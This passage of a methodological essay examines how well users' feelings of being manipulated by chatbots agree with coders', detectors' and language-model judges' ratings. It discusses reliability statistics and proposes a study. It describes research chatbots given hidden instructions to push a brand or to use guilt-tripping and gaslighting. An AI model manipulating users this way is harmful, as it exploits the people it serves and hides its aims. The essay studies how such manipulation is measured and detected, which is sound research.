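These figures are about belief change, not felt manipulation. Shen and colleagues blur the distinction a little when they write that the persuasiveness rating seems to capture "something closer to what participants actually experience", although the test did not measure what participants experienced.

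A detector could match users' feelings perfectly and still fail to predict belief change. Suppose 50 chatbots use obvious guilt trips and 50 do not. The detector flags the 50 guilt trips, and the users who received them rate manipulation at 6 while everyone else rates it at 2. In each group, half of the users change their belief by 20 points and the rest do not change it. The detector then has a correlation of 1 with the ratings and 0 with belief change.

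The outcome also made the detectors' task harder. Shen and colleagues used the absolute size of the change, so a user who moved 15 points away from the chatbot's advice counted the same as one who moved 15 points towards it. They also included the neutral chatbots, where people's beliefs still moved a great deal. The average change there was only 1.4 points, but the standard deviation was about 22. Some of that movement probably came from people placing a slider slightly differently the second time.

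Language models did much better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict a person's final belief directly. Four models' predicted changes correlated with the actual changes at between .38 and .46. Shen and colleagues conclude that the conversation alone provides meaningful information about belief change, but the models had also seen each person's initial rating, which is a strong clue. Someone who starts at 95 can hardly go up, and extreme answers tend to be less extreme the second time.

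The size of this clue is easy to estimate. If the ratings have the same spread before and after the chat, the correlation between the initial rating and the change is

−(standard deviation of the changes) / (2 × standard deviation of the ratings).

The changes had a standard deviation of about 22. Assuming the ratings had a standard deviation of 27, the result is −.41. A program that ignored the conversation and predicted that everyone would move somewhat towards the middle could then do about as well as the language models. The detectors did not have the initial rating, so their near-zero correlations cannot be compared fairly.

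### How well coders agree with one another

Users cannot agree closely with coders who disagree with each other. Contro and colleagues tested coders on conversations in which language models had written both the user's and the chatbot's lines. In most conversations, the chatbot's instructions named a manipulative tactic, such as guilt-tripping or gaslighting (making people doubt their own perceptions). In the rest, the instructions were only to be persuasive or helpful.

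After passing a test on the definitions, seven annotators rated the conversations on seven-point scales. They identified manipulation in 84 per cent of the conversations with a prescribed tactic, 75 per cent of the merely persuasive ones and 10 per cent of the helpful ones.

Judging by the figure of 75 per cent, coders and users may differ in how much manipulation they see overall, as well as in how they rank conversations. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot was also instructed to persuade, yet its users mostly disagreed that it had tried to manipulate them. But it was a different chatbot and was told to rely on evidence, so the contrast may come from how the chatbots behaved rather than from who judged them. The *ChatbotManip* conversations can't be used to check this, because their users were simulated and had no feelings to report.

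Three annotators rated the same 100 conversations. Their agreement about manipulation in general had a Krippendorff's alpha of .61, the same as in the PUPPET study. For single tactics, alpha ranged from .59 for peer pressure to .17 for negging (undermining someone's confidence with backhanded remarks). Coders apparently agree more easily on whether something is manipulative than on what kind of manipulation it is.

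Contro and colleagues also report a higher figure of .80 for manipulation in general, using Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement differently from Krippendorff's alpha. If the annotators had given yes-or-no labels, both figures would follow if pairs of annotators agreed on about 87 per cent of conversations and labelled about 78 per cent of conversations manipulative. Alpha is more relevant for a comparison with users' ratings, because a correlation depends on whether coders can tell one conversation from another.

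### What a weak correlation would mean

Suppose someone now codes the PUPPET transcripts and finds that the codes correlate with users' ratings at .30. That looks like poor agreement, but random error in both measures would have pulled the correlation down. The expected figure is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of codes × reliability of ratings).

With a reliability of .61 for the codes and an assumed .60 for a one-item rating, a true correlation of .50 would appear as .50 × √(.61 × .60), or about .30. With the single-item reliability of .71 that De Freitas and colleagues' figures imply, it would appear as .33. An observed correlation of .30 corresponds to 9 per cent shared variation, but after allowing for measurement error, users' and coders' judgements could share about a quarter of their variation.

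The calculation is only as accurate as the reliabilities, and an agreement of .61 on 17 conversations is a very rough estimate. If it behaves like an ordinary correlation, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about .18 to .84, and a true correlation of .50 could appear as anything from .16 to .35. A researcher who observed .30 and assumed the lowest reliability in that interval would calculate a nearly perfect true correlation of about .91.

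Inter-coder agreement also only approximates reliability. If one coder is consistently a point harsher than the other, alpha falls, even though the harshness doesn't affect how well either coder's scores correlate with the users'. Conversely, two coders who learned the same questionable definition will agree about conversations that they both misjudge. The formula can correct for carelessness and chance, but it counts this kind of shared mistake as reliable measurement.

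A low correlation is also what one should expect when a chatbot's instructions have only a moderate effect on users. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent disclosure raised perceived manipulation by 0.62 points. If the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.7, like those for the campaign, this is a difference of 0.36 standard deviations (*d* = 0.36). For two groups of equal size, the corresponding correlation is

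*r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 4),

which gives about .18.

If a manipulative instruction, instead of a notice, produced a difference of this size, codes that perfectly identified which chatbots had the instruction, but captured nothing else from the transcripts, would correlate with users' ratings at only .18. With a coding reliability of .61, the correlation would be about .14. A reader who saw only the .14 might conclude that the coders had failed, even though they had found nearly everything that such codes could detect.

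### Between chatbots and within one

A correlation across a whole experiment mixes two kinds of agreement. Coders and users may agree about which chatbot is more manipulative, or about which conversations with the same chatbot were more manipulative.

Suppose that 100 people talk with a neutral chatbot and 100 with a manipulative one. Coders give the neutral chatbot's transcripts an average score of 1.5 and the manipulative chatbot's an average of 5, while users give average ratings of 2 and 3.5. Within each group, the coders' scores have a standard deviation of 1, the users' ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the two are uncorrelated. The correlation across all 200 conversations is still .39, entirely because the two chatbots have different averages. Among users of the manipulative chatbot, the coders' scores don't predict who felt manipulated.

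This may be good enough for a company comparing two versions of its chatbot, since users and coders would pick the same version as the worse one. It would not help a company that wants a model to scan conversations for customers who feel manipulated by the version already in use. That requires a correlation within one condition, meaning among people whose chatbot had the same instructions and who were told the same things about it.

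The correlation within a condition will usually be lower, partly because conversations with a single chatbot differ less from one another while coders make just as many errors. Suppose half of the real variation behind the reliability of .61 comes from differences between chatbots. Within one chatbot, reliability would then fall to .44, and a true correlation of .50 would appear as .26 instead of .30.

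An intent disclosure can change how users rate a conversation without changing the transcript that coders read. A coder should give identical transcripts the same score, even if only one of the users saw a disclosure. If the users' ratings differ, the pooled correlation between ratings and codes will be lower, though neither the users nor the coder has necessarily made a mistake.

### A study that would test agreement

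A decisive study would ask the users and the coders the same questions and control what each group knows. Suppose 640 people ask a chatbot for advice on a purchase they are really considering. Half get a neutral chatbot, and half get one with a hidden instruction to sell a particular brand. Before the chat, all 640 rate how much they like that brand.

Afterwards, they rate four statements about the chatbot's conduct, such as "The chatbot talked to me in a manipulative way" and "The chatbot put pressure on me." The researcher would ask separately whether the chatbot was trying to persuade them. If one item has a reliability of .60, four comparable items have a combined reliability of about .86. Averaging the scores of three coders, each with a reliability of .61, gives about .82. A true correlation of .50 would then appear as .42, instead of .30 with one item and one coder. With 320 people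 per chatbot, compared with about 170 in each of the six PUPPET groups, the margin of error for the correlation within each chatbot's group would be about ±.09.

The coders must not know which chatbot produced a transcript. If they did, they might score the neutral chatbot's ordinary recommendations as harmless and the same recommendations from the other chatbot as a tactic. They should not know the users' ratings either, but this is hard to ensure because users sometimes reveal their feelings in the conversation. A coder who reads "stop pushing me" may raise the score because of the complaint rather than what the chatbot wrote. To measure this effect, the researcher could hide the users' messages from some coders, although the chatbot's half of a conversation will not always make sense by itself.

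The study also needs two kinds of coder. Trained coders would use written definitions of particular tactics, as Contro and colleagues' annotators did. Other members of the public, without training, would read the transcripts and answer the same four questions as the users, with "the user" in place of "me". If the untrained readers agree with the users but the trained coders do not, it is probably because the written definitions differ from the ordinary meaning of "manipulative". If neither group agrees with the users, the difference probably comes more from having taken part in the conversation, or from what the user thought of the brand beforehand.

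Next, half of the users of each chatbot would read its actual instructions, and the other half would read a text of the same length about how language models work. All of them would then answer the four questions again. The second group is a control, since people may change their answers just because they are asked twice. This group's two sets of answers would also give a direct estimate of how reliable the ratings are, though probably one that is too high, because people will remember some of their answers from a few minutes earlier. Shen and colleagues did not repeat the manipulation question after revealing the hidden incentive, so their design cannot show whether people revised their ratings.

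The coders would also score each transcript twice, first without the instructions and then with them. The researcher could then compare users and coders who have the same information, both before and after the disclosure. Suppose that, among customers of the selling chatbot, the correlation between users' and coders' scores is .15 before the disclosure and .40 after it. Much of the original disagreement would then have come from missing information. If the correlation stays at .15 and both measures are reliable, users and coders are judging the conversation differently even though they know the same facts.

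If each coder needs ten minutes per transcript, three coders would spend 320 hours on the first round of scoring, which helps explain why researchers use language models as judges. A model could score most of these transcripts after people had coded perhaps 200 of them. But the researcher would have to check that the model agrees with the human coders within each group of conversations. A model that only distinguished the selling chatbot from the neutral one could correlate well with the coders overall and still be useless for finding the conversations in which a customer felt manipulated.
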